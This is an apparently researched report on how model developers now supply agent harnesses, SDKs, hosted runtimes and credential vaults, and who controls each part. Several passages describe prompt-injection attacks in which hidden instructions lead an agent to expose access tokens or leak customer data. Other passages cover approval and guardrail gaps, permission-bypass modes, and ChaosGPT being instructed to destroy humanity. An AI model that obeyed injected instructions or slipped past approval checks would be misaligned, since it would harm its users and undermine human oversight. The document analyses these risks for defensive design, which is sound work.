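# Agent kits, hosted runtimes and ready-made agents from AI model developers: who controls agent building, and whether it makes agents safer

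## The parts of an agent and who controls them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. A chatbot stops after answering a question, but an agent asked to fix software can run it, read and change its files, and run it again without anyone typing between steps.

Making an agent usually involves two parties, a model developer and a builder. A model developer is a company that trains a frontier model and sells access to it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A builder is a person or firm that makes an agent with a model someone else trained. In 2023 builders wrote nearly all of the software around the model and used the model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Since 2025 model developers have supplied that software too. They also run it on their own servers for builders who want that,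 and sell finished agents to people who don't want to build their own. A good deal of control has moved towards model developers. Whether this makes agents safer depends on which parts of an agent they have gained control over.

### How text becomes action

Without tools, Anthropic's model Claude can only respond with text, as the company notes in the documentation for its agent software. A tool is a function that the surrounding software offers to the model, such as one that looks up the weather or runs a command. The programmer Simon Willison gives about the simplest possible example. The instructions tell the model that, if it needs the weather, it should end its reply with a short tagged request containing the function's name and a city. When a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model writes that request. The software finds the request in the reply, probably by pattern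 matching, runs the function and returns the result to the model. This surrounding software is called the harness, though some writers call it scaffolding.

The agent loop is this exchange, over and over. Anthropic works through a small example in which a programmer asks Claude to fix the failing tests for a file called auth.ts:

1. The model requests the command that runs the tests. The harness runs it and returns the output, which shows three failures.
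2. The model asks to read auth.ts and the file of tests that goes with it. The harness returns the contents of both.
3. The model requests an edit to auth.ts and then another run of the tests. The harness does both, and all three tests pass.
4. The model replies that it has fixed the bug. This reply contains no request for a tool, so the loop ends.

The harness can enforce limits whether or not the model behaves well, so it matters a great deal who can set them. In Anthropic's version, the builder can cap the number of turns, and a cap of two would have stopped the example before the edit. The builder can also add a check that runs before each tool call and rejects some of them. The model then receives the rejection as the call's result, and typically tries something else or reports that it could not proceed. GitHub, describing the same loop in its own coding agent, calls the software's role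 "purely mechanical" because the model decides whether to continue or stop. That is accurate about who makes the decisions in a normal run, but it understates what the harness can do.

The harness also controls what text the model receives at each step. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the harness appends the output of every tool call to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. A task can involve hundreds of calls, and the conversation may outgrow the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can process at once. The harness then compacts the conversation, replacing it with a shorter version. Anthropic warns builders that compaction may lose specific instructions from early in a conversation, and advises them to keep lasting rules in a file that the harness inserts again with every request.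 If a builder puts a rule such as "never touch the customer database" only in the opening message, it may be lost during a long run.

### What each part contributes

In *Components of A Coding Agent*, Raschka compares the model to an engine. The model decides what to do next, and the harness turns those decisions into a sequence of steps. How well the two fit together makes a real difference to what the agent can do. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end its work too early as it neared the limit of its context window, so the company's engineers changed the harness to clear the context at intervals. When they used the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the model no longer stopped early and the fix was unnecessary. Someone has to keep adjusting the harness as models change, and model developers give this as a main reason to leave the work to them.

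An agent's tools determine what it can do. An agent with a search tool can read the web, and one with access to a company's payment system can spend the company's money. Many tools now connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking agents to outside tools and data.

The sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which the agent runs code and edits files. It limits the damage if the code is wrong or malicious. Not every agent needs one. OpenAI's *Architecture* allows for an agent that only answers questions or calls outside services and has no built-in command line or workspace for files.

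Stored state is the saved record of one run, or session, including its model calls, tool calls and results. A crashed run can resume from this record, and a person can use it to reconstruct what the agent did. Whoever holds the record therefore has both the agent's memory and the best evidence of its conduct.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and access tokens that let an agent into other systems, and attackers want them more than any other part. Anthropic's engineers describe an early design of theirs in which the code Claude wrote ran in the same container as the tokens. A prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions hidden in something the model reads, could expose the tokens just by getting Claude to inspect its own environment. An attacker could then use them to start new, unrestricted sessions. The engineers moved the tokens to a vault outside the sandbox, and a separate program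 now fetches them when a tool needs them. OpenAI likewise warns builders that code from the agent can read any settings stored in the sandbox, and tells them to keep real secrets in a vault.

### The first arrangement

Anthropic opened Claude to outside programmers in 2023. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes the API at that time as "tokens in, tokens out", where tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes. The builder sent a prompt, the model returned a completion, and the builder made everything else on the list above.

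Outsiders quickly began building agents. LangChain, a software framework by Harrison Chase, gave builders ready components for agents, and the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital credited it with popularizing them. In March 2023 the game designer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT. A user gave it a goal, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, broke the goal into tasks, ranked them and worked through them. AutoGPT used plug-ins to browse the web and an outside memory to keep track of progress. By Sequoia's count, it passed 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub on 21 April, less than a month after its launch. *List of Autonomous LLM Agent Projects* (Konwinski, 2023) also includes OpenAI's own plug-ins alongside AutoGPT and LangChain.

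Enthusiasm for AutoGPT far exceeded its results. In his April 2023 essay *On AutoGPT*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported that the program got distracted, went in circles and left things half finished. He could find almost nothing it had accomplished apart from some market research.

People worried about how easy AutoGPT was to make. A language model does not pursue goals unless something sets it to work on them, and some people had hoped that developers would train models to answer questions and nobody would turn those models into agents. Zvi called this "Plan A" and observed that it works only if people refrain from wrapping code around the model, but people were already doing so. Seth Herd's post *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, also from April 2023, put the initial effort at about three days, with GPT-4 writing all the code for BabyAGI, a program similar to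 AutoGPT. Anyone could now start an agent and give it any goal. Somebody soon started ChaosGPT, a copy of AutoGPT with instructions to destroy humanity. Herd noted that it was too stupid to get very far.

Others were less alarmed. Zvi thought it was good that people were building agents while the models were still weak, because capable agents would then arrive gradually and with some warning. There would be no warning if someone suddenly turned a far stronger model into an agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* that such agents store their goals in text that people can read, which makes their behaviour predictable. Herd had expected an internet full of working bots within a year, but he later conceded that progress had been somewhat slower, partly because agents reasoned poorly step by step and partly because they could not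 make sense of web pages without vision. People were right in 2023 to be alarmed about who could make an agent, but the agents were not yet as capable as they feared.

### What recentralization means

When other people build agents on a closed model, its developer still controls the model. AutoGPT, for example, called GPT-4 through OpenAI's API at every step. A reader of Herd's post pointed out that if such an agent started breaking into computers, OpenAI could stop it by banning it from the API. An agent built on a model that anyone can download and run doesn't depend on the developer in this way.

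Here, recentralization means the return of control over the parts of an agent other than the model from builders to model developers. A company controls a part to the extent that it can change, inspect or stop it without the other party's help. "Return" is slightly inaccurate historically, because developers did not run agents before 2023 and then lose them. For a short time, they did decide whether their models acted at all.

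Control of an agent's parts has moved to model developers at different speeds, starting with the harness. With an agent SDK, a code library containing a harness, the developer writes the loop and the builder runs it inside its own application. With a hosted runtime, the developer also runs the loop. In OpenAI's version, OpenAI manages sessions, compaction and recovery from failures.

The company that runs the loop also holds the agent's stored state. With Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic keeps the history, the sandbox's contents and the outputs on its own servers until the builder deletes them. Anthropic therefore excludes the service from zero data retention, under which the model developer does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after answering, according to its *Claude Managed Agents overview*.

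The sandbox moves to the developer's servers only if the builder wants it to. In April 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* set out the usual complaint that hosted services, though simpler to deploy, restrict where agents run and how they reach sensitive data. OpenAI's own hosted service, released that September, answers part of this complaint by letting the builder supply the sandbox, as Anthropic also does. The agent's loop then runs on the developer's servers, while its code runs on the builder's.

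Control of credentials is also split between the developer and the builder. Anthropic and OpenAI offer vaults, but the builder decides which keys to put in them. Google leaves more to the builder. According to Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform overview*, the sandbox starts with no access to outside networks or credentials. The builder has to open any connection and is responsible for issuing keys and limiting what they can access.

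The table shows who controls each part of an agent under four arrangements. It draws on OpenAI's published comparison of its own products and the Anthropic and Google material above. The column for ready-made agents, which are finished products that users give tasks to, is based on the coding agents Codex and Claude Code.

| Part | Own harness on the API | Agent SDK | Hosted runtime | Ready-made agent |
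|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Harness: who writes it | Builder | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Harness: who runs it | Builder | Builder | Developer | User or developer, depending on the product |
| Instructions and tools | Builder | Builder | Builder | Developer sets defaults; user adds to them |
| Sandbox | Builder | Builder, who may choose a partner's | Developer, unless the builder supplies one | Developer sets the rules; it runs on the user's machine or the developer's |
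| Stored state | Builder, with storage at the developer as an option | Builder, with the same option | Developer; builder can delete it | User or developer, depending on where the agent runs |
| Credentials | Builder | Builder | Builder issues them; some developers store them | User |
| Limits and approvals | Builder | Builder | Builder chooses; developer's harness applies them | Developer sets defaults; user adjusts them |

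Some cells in the table simplify how the products work. OpenAI now offers optional hosted tools and orchestration even on its plain API, so a builder with its own harness may still hand some of the work to OpenAI. The ready-made column simplifies even more. Codex's command-line version runs on the user's own computer, its code is public, and Bolin notes that a user can point it at any service that accepts the same kind of request, which weakens even OpenAI's control over the model. Its sandbox covers only the command tool that comes with Codex, but tools that the user adds through MCP have to enforce their own limits. The desktop app, by contrast, requires a ChatGPT login and asks permission before sensitive actions, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches New Codex App For macOS Users* (2026). Control over stopping an agent can also shift. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*,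 a recurring Claude Code task stops when the user turns off the computer, unless the user has moved the task to the cloud.

### Two claims about the result

One hopeful view is that if developers write and run the harness, more agents will come under developer safeguards, meaning measures that prevent, detect or stop harmful behaviour by an agent or its user. For example, a hosted runtime with a vault makes it harder for a hurried builder to leave an access token next to code that the model wrote. The developer also holds a log of the whole run, whereas in AutoGPT's day it received only a series of model calls and had to guess what kind of agent was making them.

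The rival view is that recentralization mainly makes agents easier to build, and so more numerous. Developers advertise this ease. Anthropic promises a path from prototype to launch in "days rather than months". OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) offers a production-ready agent in a single API call and quotes a customer, Long Lake, which now sets up agents in hours. These sales claims may well be exaggerated, but if they are even roughly true, an obstacle that used to keep many agents from leaving the prototype stage is going away.

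Both views can be right, in which case the outcome depends on the size of each effect. For illustration, if hosted runtimes halved the rate of serious failures per agent but tripled the number of agents, total serious failures would rise by half. The hopeful view therefore holds only if developers, besides offering security features, look at what their position lets them see and intervene effectively when something goes wrong, and if hosted agents replace less supervised ones that people would otherwise have built.

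## Agent SDKs: the developer's harness inside the builder's application

An agent SDK saves a builder from writing the agent loop. The builder installs the library and describes the agent in a few lines, and the agent runs inside the builder's application. OpenAI recommends its SDK to builders whose own server handles deployment, tools, stored state and approvals. The model developer designs the harness and chooses the default settings.

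Anthropic found that teams with a working harness still struggled to get agents into production. They had to decide where to run a process during a task that takes several hours, how to add capacity as usage grows, and which barrier to trust to contain code the model wrote. An SDK helps with parts of this, for instance by saving sessions to disk, but the builder still has to keep the agent running.

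### One run of the OpenAI Agents SDK

OpenAI released the first versions of its kit in March 2025. Suppose a shop uses it to build a customer-service agent from the pieces in OpenAI's examples. An agent definition needs little more than a name, some instructions and a list of tools. The shop defines a receptionist agent that sorts requests and an orders agent with a tool called cancel_order, which is an ordinary function that the shop's programmers wrote.

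When a customer types "Cancel order 123", the message goes through an input guardrail if the shop has added one. A guardrail is a check that the builder writes, sometimes using a separate small agent. In the sample from OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, this agent checks whether the user wants help with maths homework, and if so the run stops with an error. The builder can make the main agent wait for the guardrail's result or start both at once. Starting both at once is quicker, but the main agent may already be working on a request that the guardrail then rejects.

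The next part of the kit, the runner, carries out the loop. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, it adds one step to the usual cycle. If the model passes the task to another agent, which OpenAI calls a handoff, the runner switches to that agent and continues. Here the receptionist hands the task to the orders agent, whose model requests cancel_order.

The shop has marked this tool as needing approval, so the runner holds the call back and returns the pending request and the saved state of the run to the shop's application. The application approves or rejects the request and resumes the run from that state, even much later. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the pause works the same way when the tool belongs to an agent further down the chain.

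The kit guarantees that the agent pauses for approval, but the builder's application determines who gives it. OpenAI's sample code prints the tool's name and approves the call on the next line, without consulting anyone. The sample is only a demonstration, but a hurried builder could put similar code into a product, and the runner would continue just as it would if a person had reviewed the call.

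Guardrails also cover only part of a run. Input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails only for the agent that gives the final answer. An input guardrail on the shop's orders agent would never have run, because the customer's message came in through the receptionist. OpenAI advises builders to put checks on the tool itself, where they run just before an irreversible action.

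### Where the trace goes

The kit also records each run by default, a feature called tracing. According to OpenAI's *Integrations and observability*, a trace normally includes the overall run, each model call, tool calls with their outputs, handoffs and guardrails. The builder can read traces in a dashboard on OpenAI's site. According to *Tracing*, the feature's guide for the Python version, the software sends traces to OpenAI's servers every few seconds. By default, they include the full text going into and out of the model and the tools.

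Builders can easily turn tracing off by setting an environment variable, calling one function, or disabling it for a single run. OpenAI's *Configuring the SDK* gives a one-line equivalent for TypeScript. Builders can also keep the trace but leave out sensitive contents, or send it to another company's monitoring service. Organizations with zero data retention cannot use OpenAI's tracing.

How much OpenAI learns from a trace depends on whose model the agent uses. If it uses an OpenAI model, the company already receives the prompts and most tool results through the API, so the trace mainly adds details such as which agent was acting and which guardrail stopped a request. Builders using another company's model can also send traces to OpenAI for free with an OpenAI key. OpenAI may then have a detailed record of what an agent running on Claude did, but it couldn't stop the agent by cutting off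 access to the model.

### The release of 15 April 2026

OpenAI's early kit was a fairly thin layer around the model, so builders who wanted an agent to work with files and commands had to add that ability themselves. OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* (2026) announced a version with a harness fitted to OpenAI's models and built-in support for sandboxes. The harness has configurable memory and file tools like those in Codex. It can run commands, edit files, connect to tools through MCP, and load extra instructions only when a task needs them.

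Builders can supply their own sandbox or use one of seven outside providers, including Cloudflare and Vercel. A manifest specifies which files go into the workspace and where results should be saved, so the same agent can move from a programmer's laptop to a rented machine. OpenAI's example is an analyst agent that receives a folder of company accounts and compares two years. Its instructions tell it to answer only from those files, but the model could ignore this instruction, so the choice of what to put in the workspace matters more.

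OpenAI tells builders to assume that attackers will try prompt injection and data theft. The new version therefore lets the harness run apart from the sandbox, which helps keep credentials away from code the model writes. It also saves snapshots, so if a sandbox fails, the agent can continue from the last snapshot in a new one. Anthropic separates the two in much the same way on its own servers. OpenAI supplies only the design; the builder or its chosen provider runs both the harness and the sandbox, and OpenAI gains no access to their machines.

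In its announcement, OpenAI says frameworks that work with any model are flexible but do not get the most out of the best models, while model developers' own SDKs often do not let builders see enough of the harness. There is little evidence that the new version does better. Oscar Health, an insurer, reports that it could now automate a clinical records task that earlier approaches had not handled reliably enough, but OpenAI chose this testimonial and it includes no measurements.

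### Claude Code as a library

Anthropic turned a finished agent, Claude Code, into a kit. Its *Agent SDK overview* says the kit gives builders the same tools, agent loop and context management that power Claude Code. The Python package contains a copy of Claude Code, and the builder's program sends its prompts to that copy.

This changes what a new agent can do before the builder has made any decisions. The shop's orders agent could use only the tools that the shop gave it. Under the Claude Agent SDK, Claude by default has the whole Claude Code set, including tools that write files and run commands, as Anthropic's *claude-agent-sdk 0.2.188* (2026) explains. Much therefore depends on the permission system, which decides whether each requested call may run. Anthropic describes six steps:

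1. **Hooks.** A hook is the builder's own code, which the harness runs at set points in the loop. It can reject the call. If it approves the call, the next two steps still apply.
2. **Deny rules.** If the call matches one, the harness refuses it, whatever the other settings.
3. **Ask rules.** If the call matches one, the harness sends it to a function in the builder's application, which can ask a person or apply a policy.
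4. **Permission mode.** This is a general setting. One mode approves file edits in the working folder, and another, bypassPermissions, approves nearly everything that gets this far.
5. **Allow rules.** If the call matches one, it usually runs. Some low-risk calls, such as reading a file in the working folder, need no rule.
6. **The builder's function.** Anything still undecided goes here.

A builder who keeps the default settings gets a fairly cautious agent. It can view the contents of its working folder, but the harness denies any tool call that needs approval, because the builder has supplied no way to approve it. Anthropic documents this default for Claude Code version 2.1.302 and later, so a builder using an older version should not rely on it.

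Builders can easily loosen these settings more than they intend. The allowed_tools setting lists tools that need no further approval, but despite its name, it doesn't limit Claude to those tools. If a builder lists only the file-reading tool and also turns on bypassPermissions, Claude can still write files and run commands. A builder might also put its safety checks in the function at the last step without realizing that calls approved earlier never reach it. The TypeScript version warns about two such cases but doesn't block anything. Checks that have to cover every call belong in a hook, which can reject a call even in bypassPermissions mode.

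A rule against editing anything in a folder called secrets stops Claude's file tools and some common shell commands, but not a script that Claude runs and that opens the files itself. Anthropic tells builders who need to prevent this to use a sandbox enforced by the operating system. Hooks, likewise, catch only what their code checks for. Anthropic's sample hook rejects any command containing the name "foo.sh", but would miss the same script under another name.

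Some protections survive nearly all of this. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code refuses to start in bypassPermissions mode with administrator rights unless it detects that it is in a sandbox. Neither a hook nor an allow rule can approve a command that Claude Code recognizes as deleting something critical, such as the user's home folder. Anthropic admits that this check can miss some commands. A builder could also bypass it by supplying a custom tool that deletes files, since a custom tool is a function in the builder's own program.

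### Defaults and options

The table compares what each kit does when a builder changes nothing with what the builder can add or remove.

| | OpenAI Agents SDK | Claude Agent SDK |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before a tool runs | Off for ordinary function tools until the builder marks them | On for calls that need approval; the builder can approve them in advance or bypass most checks |
| Automatic checks on tool calls | Optional guardrails, written by the builder | Optional hooks and deny rules, set by the builder |
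| Second model that reviews actions | The builder has to add one | Optional, through "auto" mode |
| Sandbox | Optional; the builder's own or a provider's | Optional |
| Record of the run | Goes to OpenAI by default; the builder can stop or redirect it | The builder can export it to its own monitoring system |
| Licence | MIT, an open-source licence | Anthropic's commercial terms, except for components with their own licence |
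| Models | OpenAI's by default; more than 100 others through adapters | Claude |

Anthropic's kit has stricter defaults, and it needs them because its agents can do much more from the start. OpenAI's kit relies on the builder to be careful about which tools it gives an agent. With both kits, the builder decides which actions need a person's approval and the developer isn't told when the builder changes those rules, so neither kit gives the developer oversight.

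The row on reviewing models shows that a harness can spread without one of its safeguards. OpenAI warns that applications built with the Agents SDK do not automatically inherit Codex's Auto-review feature. It tells builders to add a reviewer to their own harness and points to Codex's public review policy as one approach. For authorized cybersecurity work, it wants them to check every sensitive action against a written scope, send doubtful ones to a person, and refuse the action if the reviewer fails to respond. This advice is sensible but takes work to follow, and the builders who need it most are probably the least likely to follow it.

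### Why an open kit does not bring control

The MIT licence lets anyone copy, change and redistribute OpenAI's code. The kit also accepts other companies' models. One of OpenAI's examples runs Claude through LiteLLM, a library that gives many companies' models a common interface, though OpenAI labels this integration a beta. Google's Agent Development Kit uses the same library, and builders can run a model from OpenAI or Anthropic by supplying that company's API key.

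If the shop moves its agent to Claude, turns off tracing and runs the sandbox on its own machines, OpenAI no longer controls any part of the agent. The loop, handoffs and approval pauses still follow OpenAI's design, but OpenAI receives no prompts or traces, cannot stop a run and may not even know the agent exists. If the shop deletes the approval step from its copy of the code, OpenAI has no technical means of restoring it.

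Anthropic keeps more control, mostly through the model. The Python package is labelled as MIT-licensed, but Anthropic's commercial terms govern use of the SDK except where a component has a different licence. Anthropic also requires companies that run Claude Code itself in their products to leave the program unmodified. The connections Anthropic lists for the SDK are its own service and the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. An agent built with the SDK therefore normally depends on Claude, and whoever supplies Claude can cut it off. The same would be true if the builder had written their own harness for Claude.

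An open kit can still make agents safer, because most builders leave most defaults alone. A developer that ships good defaults, such as a pause that works properly after a handoff or a harness that keeps passwords out of the sandbox, can improve many agents it will never see. But builders are free to change these defaults, so they don't stop a builder who wants the agent to misbehave.

### Fitting the harness to the model

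If builders can write their own harness or use one that works with any model, they need a reason to choose the model developer's. Anthropic's best argument for its harness is that context resets kept Claude Sonnet 4.5 from ending its work early, but Claude Opus 4.5 turned out not to need them.

Anthropic's engineers conclude from this that a harness contains assumptions about what a model cannot do, and that these go out of date. An outdated fix can do harm, because a harness that discards context may remove something the model needs later. A builder with its own harness would have to retest each fix whenever a new model came out. The developer knows the model better and can run those tests once for all builders. Anthropic adds that compaction, tool use and caching work differently on Claude than on other models. OpenAI makes a similar argument for its April release, which it says brings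 agents closer to the way its models naturally work.

This is a good technical reason, but Anthropic overstates it by warning that an agent "breaks down" if its harness fails to keep up. In Anthropic's own example, Opus 4.5 still worked with the old resets in place, and by the company's account they were just overhead. Anthropic had also written the harness with the outdated fix, so model developers fall behind their own models too. Its engineers accept that a harness made for one narrow kind of task can do very well, which is a reason for some builders to keep writing their own.

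Tuning a harness to one developer's models also makes it harder for a builder to switch to another's. OpenAI's licence allows a builder to run Claude in a harness fitted to OpenAI's models, but the builder then loses some of the benefit that made the kit attractive. A firm that has spent a year adjusting its prompts and tools to one developer's harness may have to redo much of that work if it switches models.

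With an SDK, the builder also has to install updates. Anthropic released 14 versions of its Python package in September 2026. Each version can bring a better harness or a safer default, but an agent already in use keeps its old harness and defaults until the builder updates and tests it. A developer that runs the harness on its own servers can make these changes itself.

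## Hosted runtimes: the developer runs the agent

Anthropic opened its hosted runtime, Claude Managed Agents, as a public beta on 8 April 2026. It was still in beta that November, though Anthropic enables it by default for every API account. Google and OpenAI now have similar services, and Amazon offers one built around OpenAI's harness.

### One session of Claude Managed Agents

Suppose a shop wants a report on the previous week's late deliveries posted to a Slack channel every Monday. The shop first creates an agent, which here means a saved configuration of a model, instructions, tools, MCP servers and any skills (extra instructions for particular kinds of work). It does this once and then refers to the agent by an ID. It also creates an environment, which sets where the agent's code will run, and puts a Slack access token in a vault.

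To start a session, the shop's application names the agent, the environment and the vault, attaches a file of delivery records and sends a message describing the task. Anthropic's harness reads the message from the session's log and calls Claude. Claude returns a request to run a script that compares promised delivery dates with actual ones, so the harness starts a sandbox, runs the script there and sends back the output. Claude then requests a call to the Slack tool, which posts the summary in the channel.

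The shop's application receives these steps as events while they happen. It can redirect the agent with another message or interrupt it. After Claude finishes, the session's history stays on Anthropic's servers, so someone can ask a follow-up question the next day without explaining the task again. The shop can also schedule the agent, so it doesn't need its own program to start the job each Monday.

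Although the shop didn't write the loop, compaction or crash recovery, it still chose the instructions, the tools and the Slack token's permissions. Hosting doesn't correct a bad choice about any of these.

### Replacing a part that fails

Anthropic first ran each session's harness, log and sandbox together in one container, an isolated package of running software. If the container failed, the session was lost. When a session got stuck, Anthropic could not tell from outside whether the harness had a bug, the network had dropped a message or the container had gone offline. To find out, an engineer had to open a command line inside the container, but because it often held a customer's data, engineers in practice could not debug the problem.

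The engineers then separated the three parts. The session became an append-only log, so the harness adds events to it but does not rewrite old ones. The harness now calls the sandbox like any other tool, through the function execute(name, input) → string, which takes a tool's name and an input and returns text.

If the shop's sandbox fails while the script is running, the harness reports a failed tool call to Claude. If Claude decides to try again, the harness can set up a new sandbox from a standard recipe. Claude may have to redo work that existed only in the old sandbox.

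If the harness crashes, Anthropic starts another and gives it the session's ID. The new harness fetches the log and resumes from the last event. The old harness was writing events to the log as it ran, so nothing inside it has to survive the crash.

This design probably leaves a small gap. If the harness crashes after Slack has accepted the summary but before the log records the result, the log alone can't show whether the message was sent, and the new harness might post it again. Anthropic's engineers do not discuss this case. A duplicate Slack message is harmless, but a builder whose agent issues refunds would want a payment tool that detects repeated requests.

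The log also preserves anything that compaction removes from the conversation, such as an early instruction, so the harness can recover it later. Anthropic keeps the storage simple and leaves the choice of what to retrieve to each harness because, in its view, nobody can predict what future models will need.

### Anthropic's performance figures

Separating the parts also made sessions start faster. In the single-container design, no session could begin until its container had started and copied in any code repository, even if the agent never ran a command. Now the harness can call Claude straight away and start a sandbox only when Claude requests one.

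Anthropic measured the effect as time to first token, the wait between a session accepting work and producing the first piece of its response. The median wait fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait, which only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, fell by more than 90%. Both figures compare Anthropic's new design with its old one, and Anthropic gives no times in seconds, so a builder can't use them to judge whether the service would be faster than their existing system. The figures also cover only the start of a session. An agent that works for an hour gains little from a faster start, and one that needs a sandbox still has to wait for it later.

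Anthropic has published less about whether hosted agents do better work. Its launch announcement, *Claude Managed Agents*, reports an internal test on generating structured files. Task success was up to 10 points higher than with a standard prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. The 10-point gain is the best result rather than the average, and the announcement gives neither the success rates nor the number of tasks. A standard prompting loop is also a weak baseline, since a developer selling a product would have improved on it.

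OpenAI's evidence for its hosted service is a customer testimonial. According to OpenAI, Ciridae says its evaluation score rose from 0.71 to 0.85 and its system responded four times faster. OpenAI does not explain what the evaluation measured. Neither company has yet shown that its hosted harness outperforms a good one that a builder has written for its own task.

### How the vault works

The vault keeps access tokens where the sandbox can't reach them, to stop a prompt injection, such as an instruction hidden in one of the shop's delivery notes, from exposing them. Anthropic considered issuing tokens with narrower permissions instead, but that relies on guessing what Claude can't do with a limited token, and the guess becomes less reliable as Claude improves.

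When Claude calls the Slack tool, the request goes to a proxy, a program that stands between the agent and the outside service. The proxy uses a session-linked token in the request to fetch the Slack credential from the vault, then makes the call itself. The harness never handles the credential either. For code repositories, Anthropic uses the access token to connect the repository while setting up the sandbox, so Claude can fetch and submit code without handling the token.

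Many command-line programs don't use MCP and expect to find a key in an environment variable, a named setting on the machine where they run. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes how the service handles these:

1. The builder stores the key in the vault, along with a list of hosts that may receive it.
2. The sandbox gets a meaningless placeholder under the name that the program expects.
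3. The program puts the placeholder in a request, as if it were the key.
4. As the request leaves for a host on the list, the service swaps in the real key.

If a prompt injection makes Claude send the variable to an attacker's server, the attacker receives only the placeholder. This protection depends on the list of allowed hosts. Anthropic also lets builders allow every host, for programs whose destinations they can't predict, but strongly recommends a list.

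The builder can also restrict the swap to request headers, where most services expect a key. By default, the service also makes the swap in the request body, which often contains text the agent has been working on. An attacker could perhaps get the agent to write the placeholder into a shared page on an approved site, and the swap would then publish the real key. Builders should turn off swapping in the body unless a service needs it.

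The placeholder doesn't work with every program. A program that checks the format of its key may refuse to start, and one that uses the key to calculate a signature, as Amazon's cloud services require, will produce a wrong one. The swap also happens only in outgoing requests, so if a program exchanges its key for a temporary token, the token arrives in the sandbox in readable form. Anthropic advises builders to make such exchanges themselves and store the resulting token in the vault.

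A builder can replace or delete a credential while a session is running. The service rechecks credentials periodically, so the change takes effect without a restart, though perhaps not at once. The builder also has to guard its own API key. In a highlighted notice, an earlier edition of Anthropic's vault guide warned that anyone with an API key for the same workspace could start a session using the vaults in it.

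A vault prevents theft of a credential better than it prevents misuse. If hostile instructions in a delivery note lead Claude to post customers' addresses in Slack, the proxy will supply the Slack credential as usual, because the request looks like any other. Google says an agent on its own service may use any credential it has access to, and tells builders to provide only those whose full scope they are willing to grant. The vault still helps a good deal, because an attacker who can only mislead the agent has to work through its tools while a session is running, whereas a stolen key can be used from anywhere until someone notices.

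### A worked price

Anthropic charges its normal API rates for tokens, plus $0.08 for each hour that a session is active. Its launch page, since updated with newer features, still lists that price. According to TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure vendor that cites Anthropic's pricing documentation, Anthropic measures active time to the millisecond and doesn't count time the session spends waiting for a message.

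A coding agent might be active for two hours during a working day and process 2 million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens. Finout's *Anthropic Just Launched Managed Agents* gives the spring 2026 price of Claude Opus 4.6 as $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, with up to 90% off input cached from an earlier request. The harness resends much of the conversation at every step, so caching greatly reduces the cost. The right-hand column assumes that 80% of the input gets the full discount and leaves out the charge for writing to the cache.

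| Item | No caching | 80% of input cached |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime: 2 hours at $0.08 | $0.16 | $0.16 |
| Input: 2 million tokens | $10.00 | $2.80 |
| Output: 100,000 tokens | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Total | $12.66 | $5.46 |

The hosting costs 16 cents, or 1% to 3% of the bill. An agent active every hour of a 30-day month would cost $57.60 before token charges.

Other developers charge even less for hosting. OpenAI adds no fee for its Agents API beyond the tokens and tools an agent uses. Google does not charge for the sandbox during its preview, and says one interaction typically uses 100,000 to 3 million tokens. The developers evidently expect to earn their money from the model. A harness that keeps an agent working for hours lets them sell a lot of tokens, so they have good reason to host it for almost nothing.

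### The other hosted services

The table shows the arrangements as they stood in November 2026. For Anthropic, it describes the version that Anthropic hosts.

| Service | Who runs the loop | Where code executes | Where the record is kept | Release status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Managed Agents | Anthropic | Anthropic's sandbox, the builder's or a partner's | Anthropic's servers | Public beta since 8 April 2026 |
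| Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents | Amazon Web Services (AWS), with OpenAI's harness | AWS by default | Inside AWS | Preview since 28 April 2026 |
| Managed Agents in the Gemini API | Google | Google's sandbox | Google's servers, with the agent's files and state | Preview since 19 May 2026 |
| OpenAI Agents API | OpenAI | OpenAI's sandbox, the builder's or a partner's | OpenAI's servers | Public beta since 10 September 2026 |

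Google's service runs the Antigravity agent, which Google built on its Gemini 3.5 Flash model. Çevik and Schmid (2026) explain in *Introducing Managed Agents in the Gemini API* that a builder who wants a different agent writes its instructions and skills in plain text files and registers them under a new name. A later request can reuse the same environment with its files intact, but Google deletes an environment after seven days of inactivity.

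Google's sandbox has unrestricted outbound internet access unless the builder limits it. The sandbox in the Google Cloud edition starts with no outside connections, so a builder who moves between the two editions can't assume the same defaults. OpenAI's hosted sandbox is also open by default, but it has a restricted mode in which the builder lists up to 100 exact host names. An open connection makes it easier to install software, but it also gives a misled agent somewhere to send data. A vault protects the shop's Slack token but not the delivery records that the agent has been reading. Builders handling anything confidential should close the network first and open only what the task needs.

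OpenAI's service uses the Codex harness. OpenAI's *Agents API* describes the session as a durable instance of an agent, which can take on more tasks after it finishes one. The agent can divide a task among subagents, each with its own context. Builders can read the harness's public code, but they can't change the copy that OpenAI runs and updates.

Amazon's service divides control between a model developer and a cloud company. OpenAI (2026) announced it together with AWS as a limited preview. OpenAI supplies the model and the harness, but AWS runs the agent. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI (Preview)*, the runtime and the model's computations remain inside AWS, and each agent has its own AWS identity with defined permissions. OpenAI therefore decides how the harness works, but AWS is better placed to inspect or stop a particular agent. This arrangement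 is the main attraction for a firm that already keeps its data with AWS.

### Moving the sandbox back to the builder

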